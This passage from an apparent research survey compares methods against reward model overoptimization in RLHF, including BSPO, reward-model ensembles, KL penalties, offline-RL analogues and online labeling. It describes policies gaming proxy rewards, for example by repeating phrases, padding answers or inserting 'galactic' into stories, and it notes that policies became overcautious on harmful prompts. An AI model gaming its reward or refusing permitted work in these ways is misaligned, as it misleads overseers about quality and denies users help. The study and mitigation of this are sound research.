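The first two rows contain mostly requests for help, and the last two test how the model handles harmful requests. On the requests for help, InfoRM's performance did not decline even without a penalty, so the distance penalty added little, while the KL penalty limited the policy's improvement. On the harmful requests, performance without a penalty fell late in training, and both penalties helped. A constraint in feature space thus seems to reduce performance less than a KL penalty does when no constraint is needed. However, GPT-4 both flagged the bad responses and judged the winners, so any errors it made could affect both results.

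The region surrounds the starting model's responses, not those in the preference data. The two differ in these experiments because the starting models were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, while the reward models were trained on Anthropic's preference data. The same mismatch affects KL and chi-squared penalties and the prediction-error penalty of Yu and colleagues. Computing m and Σ from the preference data would be a simple change, but Miao and colleagues do not report testing it.

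Keeping a policy's responses close to the preference data may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report more reward hacking in policies whose responses were closer to the reward model's training data in feature space. However, they compared only three training settings and measured closeness by angle, which worked poorly in Miao and colleagues' comparison.

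Some methods, such as *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025), resemble support constraints but serve another purpose. This one removes every token whose probability is below about 0.0000023 times that of the most likely token, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. It does so to keep reinforcement learning numerically stable, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the policy can compute very different probabilities for very unlikely tokens. The probabilities come from the policy itself, so the set of allowed tokens changes as the policy does. If the reward model overrates a phrase and training gradually makes it more likely, its tokens stay in the set. Protection against reward errors requires a fixed standard, ideally one based on the responses that labelers compared.

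## Direct comparisons as optimization pressure rises

Most researchers work on either uncertainty penalties or support constraints, so few have tested both on the same task. Dai and colleagues made the most direct comparison when they introduced BSPO, which lowers the value of tokens that the preference data do not support. Ono and colleagues later included both approaches among their baselines, and Miao and colleagues ran ensembles alongside a KL penalty. The two approaches have been alternatives for longer in offline control, where the data record simulated robots' actions instead of preferences between texts.

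### Six methods and one gold model

The gold model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which Dai and colleagues trained on 57,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They used its labels on 30,000 pairs to train proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers optimized it against each proxy with BSPO and with five other methods:

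- PPO without a KL penalty
- PPO with a KL penalty
- Constrained PPO
- PPO on the lowest score from four reward models
- PPO on the mean score from four reward models, minus their variance

Constrained PPO, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to stop the proxy reward at the level where further gains begin to hurt. To find that level, Dai and colleagues ran ordinary PPO several times, noted the proxy reward at which the gold reward started to fall, and took the most conservative value. The policy then learns to stay close to the reference model while holding the proxy reward at this target. A weight m, which changes during training, combines two advantages:

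A = (1 − m) · A_KL + m · A_r

A_KL is higher for responses that keep the policy close to the reference model, and A_r is higher for responses with a high proxy reward. While the proxy reward is below the target, m rises toward 1 and training mostly works to increase the proxy reward. Above the target, m falls, and if it becomes negative, training pushes the proxy reward back down. The method needs the gold reward to set its target, so developers without a gold model could not use it in this form.

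With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward rose throughout training and finished highest. Most of the other methods overoptimized, including the ensembles. Constrained PPO held the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing, and training was unstable. A cap on the proxy reward does not determine quality, because a policy that gives padded answers can receive the same proxy reward as one that gives accurate answers.

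BSPO kept its lead in two variations with the 1.1-billion-parameter proxy. Adding 15% label noise lowered every method's gold reward, but BSPO's still didn't decline during training. In the other, the proxy was trained on only 20,000 pairs from AlpacaFarm, a smaller dataset, and was less accurate. PPO and the worst-case ensemble overoptimized earlier, while BSPO's gold reward kept rising.

With the variance penalty, the ensemble produced responses close to the maximum length, as ordinary PPO did. With the worst-case rule, it produced shorter ones, probably because at least one reward model scored very long answers lower, and the worst-case rule used that low score in full while the variance penalty gave it less weight.

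### Unsupported tokens and distance from the reference model

The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply under the methods that overoptimized but not under BSPO. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that BSPO works by avoiding responses the reward model cannot score reliably. But BSPO penalizes unsupported tokens, so the low count shows that the penalty changed the policy's behavior without showing that this change raised the gold reward.

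In a second comparison, Dai and colleagues tested PPO with several KL coefficients against BSPO and plotted gold reward against KL divergence. The KL-penalized policies started to overoptimize at divergences where BSPO's gold reward was still rising. They conclude that the region around the reference model does not match the region where the proxy is accurate, so a KL penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization also rules out good responses further from the reference model.

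The plot fits this explanation but can't establish it alone, because the same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization pressure in different methods. BSPO's higher final gold reward is better evidence for BSPO than the larger divergence it tolerated.

### A test with GPT-4o as the judge

In all these experiments, the gold model both labeled the data and scored the results. For a more realistic test, Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o compare the policies' responses. They saved each policy after 79 and 158 training steps, compared every pair of saved models, and converted the win rates into Elo scores. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%. The starting model scored 1178:

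| Method | Elo, step 79 | Elo, step 158 | Win rate against the starting model, step 158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1182 | 1164 | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 1202 | 1195 | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 | 61.5% |

The order matches the gold-model experiments, but some of the differences are small. Dai and colleagues call PPO's decline severe, though its 18-point Elo drop equals only about 2.5 percentage points in win rate. Most of the published win rates are consistent with 252 prompts and ties counted as half. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The earlier PPO model had a 52.6% win rate against the later one, and the earlier worst-case model had a 51.6% win rate against its later version, so chance could explain both declines.

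BSPO's improvement is clearer. Its final model beat the starting model by almost four standard errors. It also beat the final worst-case model by about two standard errors, with a win rate of 56.8%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that BSPO reached a better policy, but it provides little evidence about whether the ensemble had begun to overoptimize.

The test also involves no human judgments. The preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, an earlier model from the same developer as GPT-4o. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, a policy that learns to produce such answers will score higher in this comparison than it would with human judges.

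Dai and colleagues also compared BSPO with DPO and with RPO, Liu and colleagues' method, which adds a supervised term to DPO. BSPO won 73.7% of comparisons with DPO and 70.3% with RPO. DPO and RPO still beat ordinary PPO, winning 62.3% and 66.6% of comparisons respectively. Dai and colleagues attribute much of BSPO's advantage to reinforcement learning's ability to try new responses, which DPO and RPO lack. The result therefore does not isolate the effect of the support constraint.

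### Whether the ensembles had a fair chance

Coste and colleagues found that, under PPO, ensembles needed a small KL penalty to stop overoptimization. Dai and colleagues found that ensembles still overoptimize, but their ensemble objectives contain no KL term, and their published settings list no KL coefficient for them. Their result is therefore what one would expect from the earlier work. Whether an ensemble with a small KL penalty would have matched BSPO remains untested.

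It is less clear whether BSPO itself ran with a KL penalty. Its published algorithm includes one, which Dai and colleagues say they kept because the two methods are compatible, but the table of settings lists no coefficient for it. They say the comparison with the KL-only method was fair but make no similar statement about the ensembles. If BSPO ran with even a small KL penalty and the ensembles ran without one, that difference could explain part of BSPO's lead.

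The ensembles were also of a weaker kind, because all four members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their random seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from members with different pretraining. Developers would probably use the weaker kind too, though, since they rarely have several pretrained versions of one model. The published settings also omit the weight on the variance penalty, and if that weight is too small, the method is almost the same as averaging.

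Gold reward could still decline under BSPO in longer runs. In the reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues, gold reward peaks where log d = a/b − 1, with d the square root of the KL divergence. If a/b is 3, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 55 nats. Halving b moves it to about 22,000 nats, far beyond ordinary runs. So an experiment in which gold reward never falls doesn't show whether a method eliminates overoptimization or only halves b.

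### An independent test

The only test of BSPO against an uncertainty penalty by other researchers comes from Ono and colleagues, who wrote their own implementation from the published description. They compared methods on summarizing Reddit posts and on following the instructions in AlpacaFarm. The policies had 1 to 3 billion parameters, and a gold model compared their responses with the datasets' reference responses. The table gives win rates in percent for each policy size. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in this study, also had a KL penalty:

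| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble with an uncertainty penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
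| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |

BSPO beat the ensemble on three of the four summarization models but lost to it on the fourth and on both instruction-following models. It did worse than AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last layer, on five of the six models. These results don't support a general ranking of the two approaches. The choice of uncertainty estimate mattered as much as the choice between an uncertainty penalty and a support constraint.

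The drawback of BSPO's constraint is clearest with the largest summarization model. BSPO reached a win rate of only 63.1% there, while GRPO with a KL penalty reached 89.9%, so the proxy was evidently reliable. With the smallest model, BSPO nearly doubled GRPO's final win rate of 21.0%. On instruction following, none of the three methods clearly improved on the starting model.

The experiment has several limitations. The BSPO and ensemble figures come from single runs for the two larger summarization models and for instruction following. Where the researchers repeated runs, the standard deviation was as high as 7 points. The ensemble had three members, which Coste and colleagues had found noticeably worse than four, and each member was smaller than the single reward model the other methods used. Making all three as large as that model did not help on the smallest summarization model, where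 the win rate was 5.9%. Ono and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which had the highest win rate in five of the six cases.

The short responses may also have put BSPO at a disadvantage, because they give a token-level test fewer chances to detect a problem. The summaries were at most 53 or 63 tokens long, while Dai and colleagues set a maximum length of 512.

Two published examples show one failure of each method. Asked for the seven most iconic locations in Colorado, the BSPO policy repeated "Denver, Colorado" over and over, and the gold model scored this answer well below the ensemble policy's. Each repeated token is a likely continuation of the text before it, so the token test allows the repetition. For a Reddit post about how to let someone down gently, the ensemble policy wrote a summary that mostly repeated the word "help." The penalty would have discouraged this summary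 only if the reward models had disagreed about it. These examples don't show how common such failures were, because Ono and colleagues chose them.

On the smallest summarization model, GRPO's win rate peaked at 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%. Stopping at the peak would have beaten the final results of the ensemble, BSPO and AdvPO, but developers can't see that peak without a gold model, which is why protection against reward model error is useful. Gemma 3, a judge unrelated to the gold model, gave lower win rates on this task but ranked the methods in the same order.

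### Ensembles against a KL penalty

Miao and colleagues' results allow an indirect comparison between ensembles and constraints on the policy, though they did not set out to make one. They trained policies with InfoRM, their compressed reward model, and had GPT-4 compare the responses with those of other policies, including ones trained with a standard reward model, with and without a KL penalty, and with ensembles under three rules. A KL penalty is a weaker restriction than a support constraint, but both limit the policy without estimating uncertainty.

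The table gives InfoRM's lead, its win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points. A smaller number means that the opponent did better. The prompts come from the test sets of Anthropic's preference data, one with ordinary requests for help and one with harmful requests:

| Opponent | Qwen 2.5, helpful | Qwen 2.5, harmful | Llama 3, helpful | Llama 3, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 57.7 | 63.8 | 20.4 | 62.7 |
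| Standard reward model with a KL penalty | 47.4 | −8.1 | 51.0 | −2.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 12.8 | 29.7 | 16.0 | 41.0 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 28.6 | 35.7 | 14.5 | 36.5 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 25.3 | 36.5 | 17.1 | 42.3 |

The ensembles did much better than the KL penalty on requests for help but much worse on harmful requests. The researchers had found more reward hacking on harmful requests, where policies often became overcautious. Ensembles reduced the damage there but left most of it, as one would expect if all their members overrated refusals. The KL penalty kept the policy from moving far enough to exploit this error. On requests for help, where there was less to exploit, it mainly held back improvement, and with Llama 3 it did worse than no protection.

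Each policy trained on an equal mix of both kinds of prompt, so the same KL coefficient applied to both. This setup favors methods whose strength varies with the response, such as uncertainty penalties and support constraints, provided that they can detect the error. As in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the cautious ensemble rules had no consistent advantage over the mean. The comparison is only approximate, because a policy that does better than another against InfoRM might not beat that other policy directly.

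Miao and colleagues also combined InfoRM with their distance penalty, which keeps responses near the reference model's in feature space. The combination beat every ensemble, but most of its lead came from the InfoRM reward model. Against the worst-case ensemble, adding the distance penalty increased InfoRM's lead by 2 to 9 points across the four columns. A fairer test would apply the distance penalty and the ensemble to the same kind of reward model.

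### The longer contest in offline control

Researchers have compared cautious methods for offline control since about 2020, often on a benchmark called D4RL. Its best-known tasks involve three simulated robots, halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d. The algorithm gets a fixed set of recorded movements, usually a million steps, and has to learn a policy that makes the robot run or hop. The researchers then test the policy in the simulator, which gives its true reward. The main methods apply caution in different places:

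| Method | How it avoids overrated actions | Needs an uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Lowers the reward where its learned simulator is uncertain | Yes |
| COMBO | Lowers the value of simulated actions outside the data | No |
| CQL | Lowers the value of actions that are rare in the data | No |
| TD3+BC | Trains the policy partly to imitate the recorded actions | No |
| SPOT | Penalizes actions with a low estimated probability in the data | No |
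| SAC-N | Uses the lowest of N value estimates | Yes |
| EDAC | Does the same and trains the estimates to differ | Yes |

SPOT is closest to BSPO, and Dai and colleagues cite SPOT as an inspiration for treating the preference data as the output of a policy. TD3+BC resembles RPO, since both add an imitation term to the objective. SAC-N applies the worst-case rule to value estimates instead of reward models.

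CQL is closely related to the chi-squared penalty. Suppose there is a single decision, the data contain action a with frequency μ(a), and r̂(a) is its estimated reward. CQL chooses values Q that minimize

c · ( E_π[Q] − E_μ[Q] ) + ½ · E_μ[ (Q − r̂)² ]

The first term lowers the values of actions the policy prefers and raises those of actions in the data, with weight c. Setting the derivative to zero gives

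Q(a) = r̂(a) − c · ( π(a)/μ(a) − 1 )

For an action the policy chooses half the time, the deduction is zero if the action makes up half the data and 49c if it makes up 1%. Averaged over the policy's actions, the deduction is c · χ²(π ‖ μ). CQL therefore uses the same divergence as Huang and colleagues but measures it from the data instead of from a reference model.

### Two opposite conclusions about uncertainty

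MOPO learns a simulator of the robot from the data and then trains the policy in it. Several versions of the simulator predict each movement, and the policy loses reward where the prediction is uncertain. Tianhe Yu, who led this work, dropped the uncertainty estimate in a later method, *COMBO*. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) report that such estimates were inaccurate and led to poor performance in some cases. COMBO instead lowers the value of situations and actions that occur in the simulator but not in the data.

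COMBO's developers report that it matched or beat earlier offline methods on standard benchmarks and outperformed them on tasks that required generalizing to related but unseen problems. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes COMBO's main improvement over MOPO and similar methods as not using an uncertainty estimate, because such estimates can be hard to obtain and can be wrong.

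A few months after COMBO, An and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021). They tested two new methods, SAC-N and EDAC, on the three robots with six datasets each. Both methods matched or beat the previous best results on every task, and EDAC did slightly better than SAC-N.

The researchers also measured how far each policy's actions were from the recorded ones. They attribute the success of SAC-N and EDAC to penalizing unfamiliar actions only when the value estimates disagree. CQL penalizes all unfamiliar actions, including those whose value the data determine well. Pessimism had the same advantage over a support constraint in Zhu and colleagues' four-response example.

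SAC-N needed very large ensembles to achieve this. On the hopper tasks, it needed 200 to 500 value networks, while EDAC needed fewer than 50. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble for stable performance.

Ensemble size matters so much partly because it sets the strength of the penalty. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest of 4 is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 50 is 2.25 below, and the lowest of 500 is 3.04 below. Relative to the spread of the estimates, the four-member worst-case ensembles in Dai and colleagues' experiments thus applied about a third of the penalty that SAC-N applies with 500 networks.

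Adding networks to the ensemble strengthens the penalty only if their estimates differ. EDAC therefore trains its networks so that their estimates change in different ways as the action moves away from the recorded one. The estimates then vary more on unfamiliar actions, so a smaller ensemble can apply the same penalty. Zhai and colleagues pursue the same goal for reward models with their diverse LoRA ensemble.

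COMBO judged MOPO's estimate of a simulator's error, while An and colleagues judged SAC-N's and EDAC's estimates of uncertainty in the value of an action, so both conclusions can be right. The results suggest that a good uncertainty estimate can outperform a general restriction to the data, but that using a poor estimate is worse than using none.

### Comparisons under equal tuning

However, published benchmark scores are a weak basis for ranking these methods. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many supposedly offline methods depend on extensive testing in the real environment. Researchers train many versions with different settings, test them all in the simulator, and report the best. The amount of testing differs between papers and often goes unreported, so a higher score may reflect more tuning.

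Some papers also choose different settings for each task. Jackson and colleagues argue that this amounts to proposing a different method each time. They define a method as an algorithm plus a range of values for each setting, and the ranges must stay the same across datasets. A method that uses an ensemble of 500 members on one task and far fewer on another would have to include both sizes in its range and account for the search needed to choose between them.

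Their evaluation makes the cost of tuning explicit:

1. Draw settings at random from the method's fixed range and train 20 policies.
2. Pick 8 of these policies at random.
3. Let a selection algorithm test them one episode at a time, and choose the policy that looks best after a given number of episodes.
4. Record that policy's true average reward, and repeat the process 500 times.

A method that works with almost any setting does well after a few test episodes, while one that is sensitive to its settings needs many. Earlier work that varied the number of test runs concluded that simple imitation of the data outperformed every other method it tested. Imitation is the most restrictive way to stay within the data, but it has few settings to get wrong.

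Jackson and colleagues also reimplemented the main methods in a common framework, because differences in code can affect results as much as differences in ideas. They describe the state of the art as ambiguous, with no method strong on all datasets. They recombined parts of existing methods into two new ones that substantially outperformed established baselines. One trains a policy directly from the data, and the other uses a learned simulator.

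The language model comparisons have the same weakness. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by win rate under the gold model, on the same prompts they used for the final evaluation. They tried six values of their own method's main setting, four for AdvPO and three for BSPO. If chance typically shifts each measured win rate by 5 points, the best of six equally good settings will look about 6 points better than it is, and the best of three about 4, which gives a small advantage to the method with more settings. A developer without a gold model would also have to choose the penalty weight or support threshold some other way, and none of these experiments measures how much quality would be lost as a result.

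### What carries over to language models

MOPO's uncertainty comes mainly from its simulator, which has to learn the physics that determine a robot's next state. Preference optimization needs no such simulator, because a language model's next state is just the existing text plus one token. COMBO's criticism of simulator uncertainty therefore does not apply directly to reward model ensembles, whose quality depends on how well their disagreement tracks reward errors.

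Control tasks also involve long sequences of actions with a reward at each step, up to 1,000 in the D4RL robot tasks. The algorithm computes the value of an early action from its estimates for later ones, so one overrated action can raise the values of everything that leads to it. Taking the lowest of many estimates limits how far such errors spread. In preference optimization, the reward model scores the finished response once, and the error does not pass through a chain of estimates before it reaches the reward. An ensemble of reward models therefore has less to correct than an ensemble of value networks, and the gains in control may overstate what it can do for language models.

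The number of possible outputs differs even more. An action for the hopper robot is three numbers, and similar numbers usually produce similar movements, so a million recorded steps can cover much of the space near the recorded behavior. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of an answer. Estimates of both support and uncertainty have to generalize across texts, and an error in either can make a bad response look familiar.

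Ensembles as large as SAC-N's would be impractical for full reward models. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so 200 of them would need 2.8 terabytes, and each would have to score every response. Small ensembles can apply an equally strong penalty by subtracting a larger multiple of their standard deviation, but this also magnifies the errors in estimating that standard deviation from only four or five members.

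The rewards in D4RL's data are also the ones the benchmark uses for evaluation. Value estimates go wrong because the data are incomplete, and disagreement between networks can reveal that kind of error. Preference labels add human biases, and every reward model trained on them can learn the same biases. The success of SAC-N and EDAC is therefore evidence that ensembles can handle limited data, but not that a larger ensemble would have prevented the lists and overlong summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

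## How much optimization the preference data can support

Uncertainty penalties and support constraints both try to make the best use of a fixed set of preference labels. Aouad and colleagues studied how much gold reward any method can gain from such a set, and found that the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference model that a policy may reach. Because of the logarithm, adding more data of the same kind improves a policy slowly, so it also matters which outputs labelers compare and whether they compare new ones during training.

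### A ceiling on the gain

In the model behind this law, each possible response suits any given prompt with probability p and has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. Developers choose M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards, and the reference model also picks responses without regard to reward. The gain is a policy's average gold reward minus the reference model's.

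The KL budget limits the gain through a general inequality, which holds for any quantity f:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[ exp(f) ]

Let f be the gain multiplied by a positive number t. Under the reference model the gain follows a normal distribution, so the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

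The data limit the gain even when the KL budget is unlimited. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. Because rewards are independent, choosing any other response brings no expected gain. Let Z be the largest gain among the suitable compared responses, or zero if they are all below average. The average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2), because the exponential of a maximum cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and choosing the best t bounds the average of Z by σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). Together, the two limits give

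gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The data can therefore support a KL budget of at most about log(pM). If σ = 1 and p = 1, the budget is 9.9 nats with 10,000 comparisons, and the ceiling on the gain is 4.45. With 100,000 comparisons, the budget is 12.2 nats and the ceiling is 4.94. Ten times as many comparisons add only log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats to the budget and raise the ceiling by 11%. In best-of-n sampling, 2.3 nats is the difference between n = 1,000 and n = 10,000. Because developers do not know p, they can use this law to decide how much to raise the budget as they collect more comparisons, but not to set the initial budget.

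Past this budget, the ceiling stays flat. To prove that a policy can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the expected gold reward given the labels. This proxy gives an average score to any response that nobody compared, so further optimization never lowers the expected gold reward. A trained reward model may overrate such a response, and an uncertainty penalty or a support constraint can prevent the resulting loss of gold reward. Neither can raise the policy above the ceiling, because the ceiling applies to every way of using the labels.

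### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, formed 300 pairs per prompt, and labeled the pairs with the gold model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, adding prompts to increase M. They then recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

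This peak followed a + b√(log M), with R² between 97% and 99% across proxy sizes. For the smallest proxy, R² was 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for growth proportional to √M and 57.1% for growth proportional to M. The fits were almost the same when the researchers reweighted the responses to match the exact KL-regularized policy. Drawing the labels from the Bradley-Terry model changed about a third of them and lowered R² to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

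The experiment is better evidence for slow growth than for the square root specifically. Plain log M fit the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The fits are to the height of the peak, so they do not directly test the rule for setting the KL budget. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

The theory does not fully explain the result either. In the experiment, each response appeared in only one pair. If rewards were independent, as the theory assumes, the winner of a single comparison would have an expected gain of 0.56σ, and more pairs of this kind would not help. Labelers had also not compared any of the test responses. The growth must therefore come from the reward model generalizing from one response to another, which the theory represents only through p.

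Within the theory, the choice of pairs matters a great deal. The table gives the expected gain from 10,000 error-free comparisons with σ = 1 and p = 1:

| Comparisons | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 10,000 separate pairs | 0.56 |
| Every pair among 141 responses | 2.6 |
| Each new response against the best so far | 3.85 |
| Upper bound | 4.45 |

Aouad and colleagues use the all-pairs design in their proof. Comparing each new response with the best so far does better because each label determines the next comparison. This is not possible with a dataset collected in advance.

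### What the policy's samples add without labels

PPO generates new responses during training, but nobody labels them. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that even these unlabeled samples help. DPO can fail badly unless the reference model covers every response, while PPO-style training needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of that model.

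A small error can make DPO fail. Suppose the reference model produces only two of three possible responses, and DPO's implied rewards for both are too low by 0.01. With β = 0.1, each of these two responses then has about 90.5% of its ideal probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. This makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite, but DPO's loss does not reflect it. PPO would sample the third response and incur the KL penalty.

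If learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the ideal PPO policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′/β. This limit is weak. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, it is 20 nats, enough for a policy to always give a response that the reference model writes about once in 485 million attempts. Song and colleagues therefore suspect that a KL penalty is too weak to give a single-policy guarantee.

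They also add a KL penalty on the policy's own samples to DPO and call the resulting method HyPO. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred the output of a 2.8-billion-parameter HyPO model to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO. HyPO also had a lower KL divergence, 49 compared with 69 for DPO.

### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Developers can also refit the reward model to the old labels as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each preference pair a weight in the reward model's loss:

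w = π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x) / ( π_ref(y_w | x) · π_ref(y_l | x) )

If the current policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write each response in a pair, the pair counts four times as much in the refit. A reward model too simple to be accurate everywhere then becomes more accurate on the kind of response the policy now writes. After each refit, the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy.

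With a 1-billion-parameter summarization policy, three rounds of the method achieved a 73.6% win rate under a gold model, compared with 62.9% for PPO. The weights probably contributed little to this gain, because Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001 to keep them stable. A pair that has become a million times more likely therefore counts only 1.4% more. In a separate single-seed test, PPO reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the KL reference point while keeping the old reward model reached 67.5%, about two-thirds of the full method's improvement over PPO. These results are better evidence that a fixed reference model restrained the policy too much than that reweighting repaired the reward model.

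*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another such method, which adapts the reward model to the current policy's unlabeled responses during PPO. Its PPO policies trained faster and generalized better to a separate test set. These methods can make old labels more useful for new responses, but they cannot reveal that people dislike something nobody has compared.

### New labels on the policy's own outputs

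Labels on the policy's own outputs provide information about answers that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose the reference model gives a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model overrates it. Labelers would probably see no such answer among 2,000 responses from the reference model. If optimization raises its share to 10%, they would see about 200 among 2,000 responses from the new policy. Their labels would reduce the uncertainty about these answers and bring them into the support of the preference data. An uncertainty penalty could then penalize them less, and a support constraint could allow them.

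*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how on-policy preference learning builds on itself. Each batch of labels moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more of the responses the best policy would give. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the best policy, and let ε be the remaining error in the policy's weights. Training only on the starting policy's responses takes about C/ε² labels, while repeated DPO on fresh responses takes about C·ln(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore requires about 100 times as many labels with the first method, but only about twice as many with the second.

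Averaging out noise in the labels takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons even with perfect coverage, so the logarithm can describe only how poor coverage increases the number of comparisons needed. The theorem also assumes that the policy is linear in known features and that each batch is larger than a threshold that depends on C. If the starting policy almost never produces a good response, even the first useful batch requires many comparisons.

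*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of preference labeling. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of its answers, and a new 70-million-parameter reward model learned from those labels. PPO then ran for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences, but some overoptimization remained, and the gains had largely leveled off after the third round.

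Training on the labels from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round this meant four times as much data. The runs that used only the latest labels kept the amount of data constant across rounds and also avoided the collapse at large divergences, so it mattered which responses the gold model had labeled, not just how many.

Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging and the worst-case rule both came close to the results of pooling the data. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it could not recover from earlier overoptimization, even though new labels can correct the reward model. The policy's mean gold reward stayed at or below zero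 in the third and fourth rounds.

### When the policy finds new errors

Repairing known errors may not be enough. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model for clinical counseling and creative writing. After training with the reward model alone, about 60% of counseling replies started with "Okay," and almost every story contained the word "galactic," whatever the prompt.

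The reward model was retrained after about 15,000 preference pairs, designed to discourage the habits the counseling policy had exploited, were added to the original 30,000 or so. With the retrained model, the policy's scores on an outside counseling benchmark still rose and then fell, and the policy exploited mostly different habits. Responses for the new pairs were selected by a rule rather than by psychologists. The rule chose responses that showed none of the known habits and already scored well under the old reward model, so it could preserve that model's other errors. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

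Baldo and colleagues had more success by adding penalties during training. Every five steps, a separate language model reviews 32 of the policy's responses and their rewards for bad habits that the reward model seems to score too highly. It can add a description of one habit to a list. A smaller model checks every response against this list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5 points. The penalties raised the average benchmark score late in training from 3.39 to 3.84 for counseling and from 56.0 to 60.8 for writing. Both improved scores also exceeded the best score that training on the reward model alone reached at any point.

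These penalties use another model's judgment, so they can catch errors that a whole ensemble would share, and the ceiling for M comparisons does not apply to them. But they act only after a habit has appeared, and they depend on a language model to recognize it.

### Caution and the search for useful labels

A penalty discourages responses with uncertain reward, but developers choosing what to label have reason to seek them out, because their labels would often be the most informative. A strict support constraint goes further by preventing the policy from ever writing an unsupported response. Labelers therefore never see one, and the constraint remains in place whether such responses are good or bad.

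*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) starts from optimism, which favors uncertain responses instead of penalizing them. According to the paper, the main difficulty is finding the uncertain comparisons that matter most for improving the policy.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, using labels from a much larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 prompts and uses disagreement among several output heads to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched an offline method that used 200,000.

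A tenfold reduction in labels can reflect only a modest improvement in quality. If offline gains grow as slowly as Aouad and colleagues found, matching even a modestly better policy takes ten times as many offline labels. Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold reduction at one million labels, but they extrapolated that figure. The labeling model also judged the results, so the evaluation could not reveal that model's biases.

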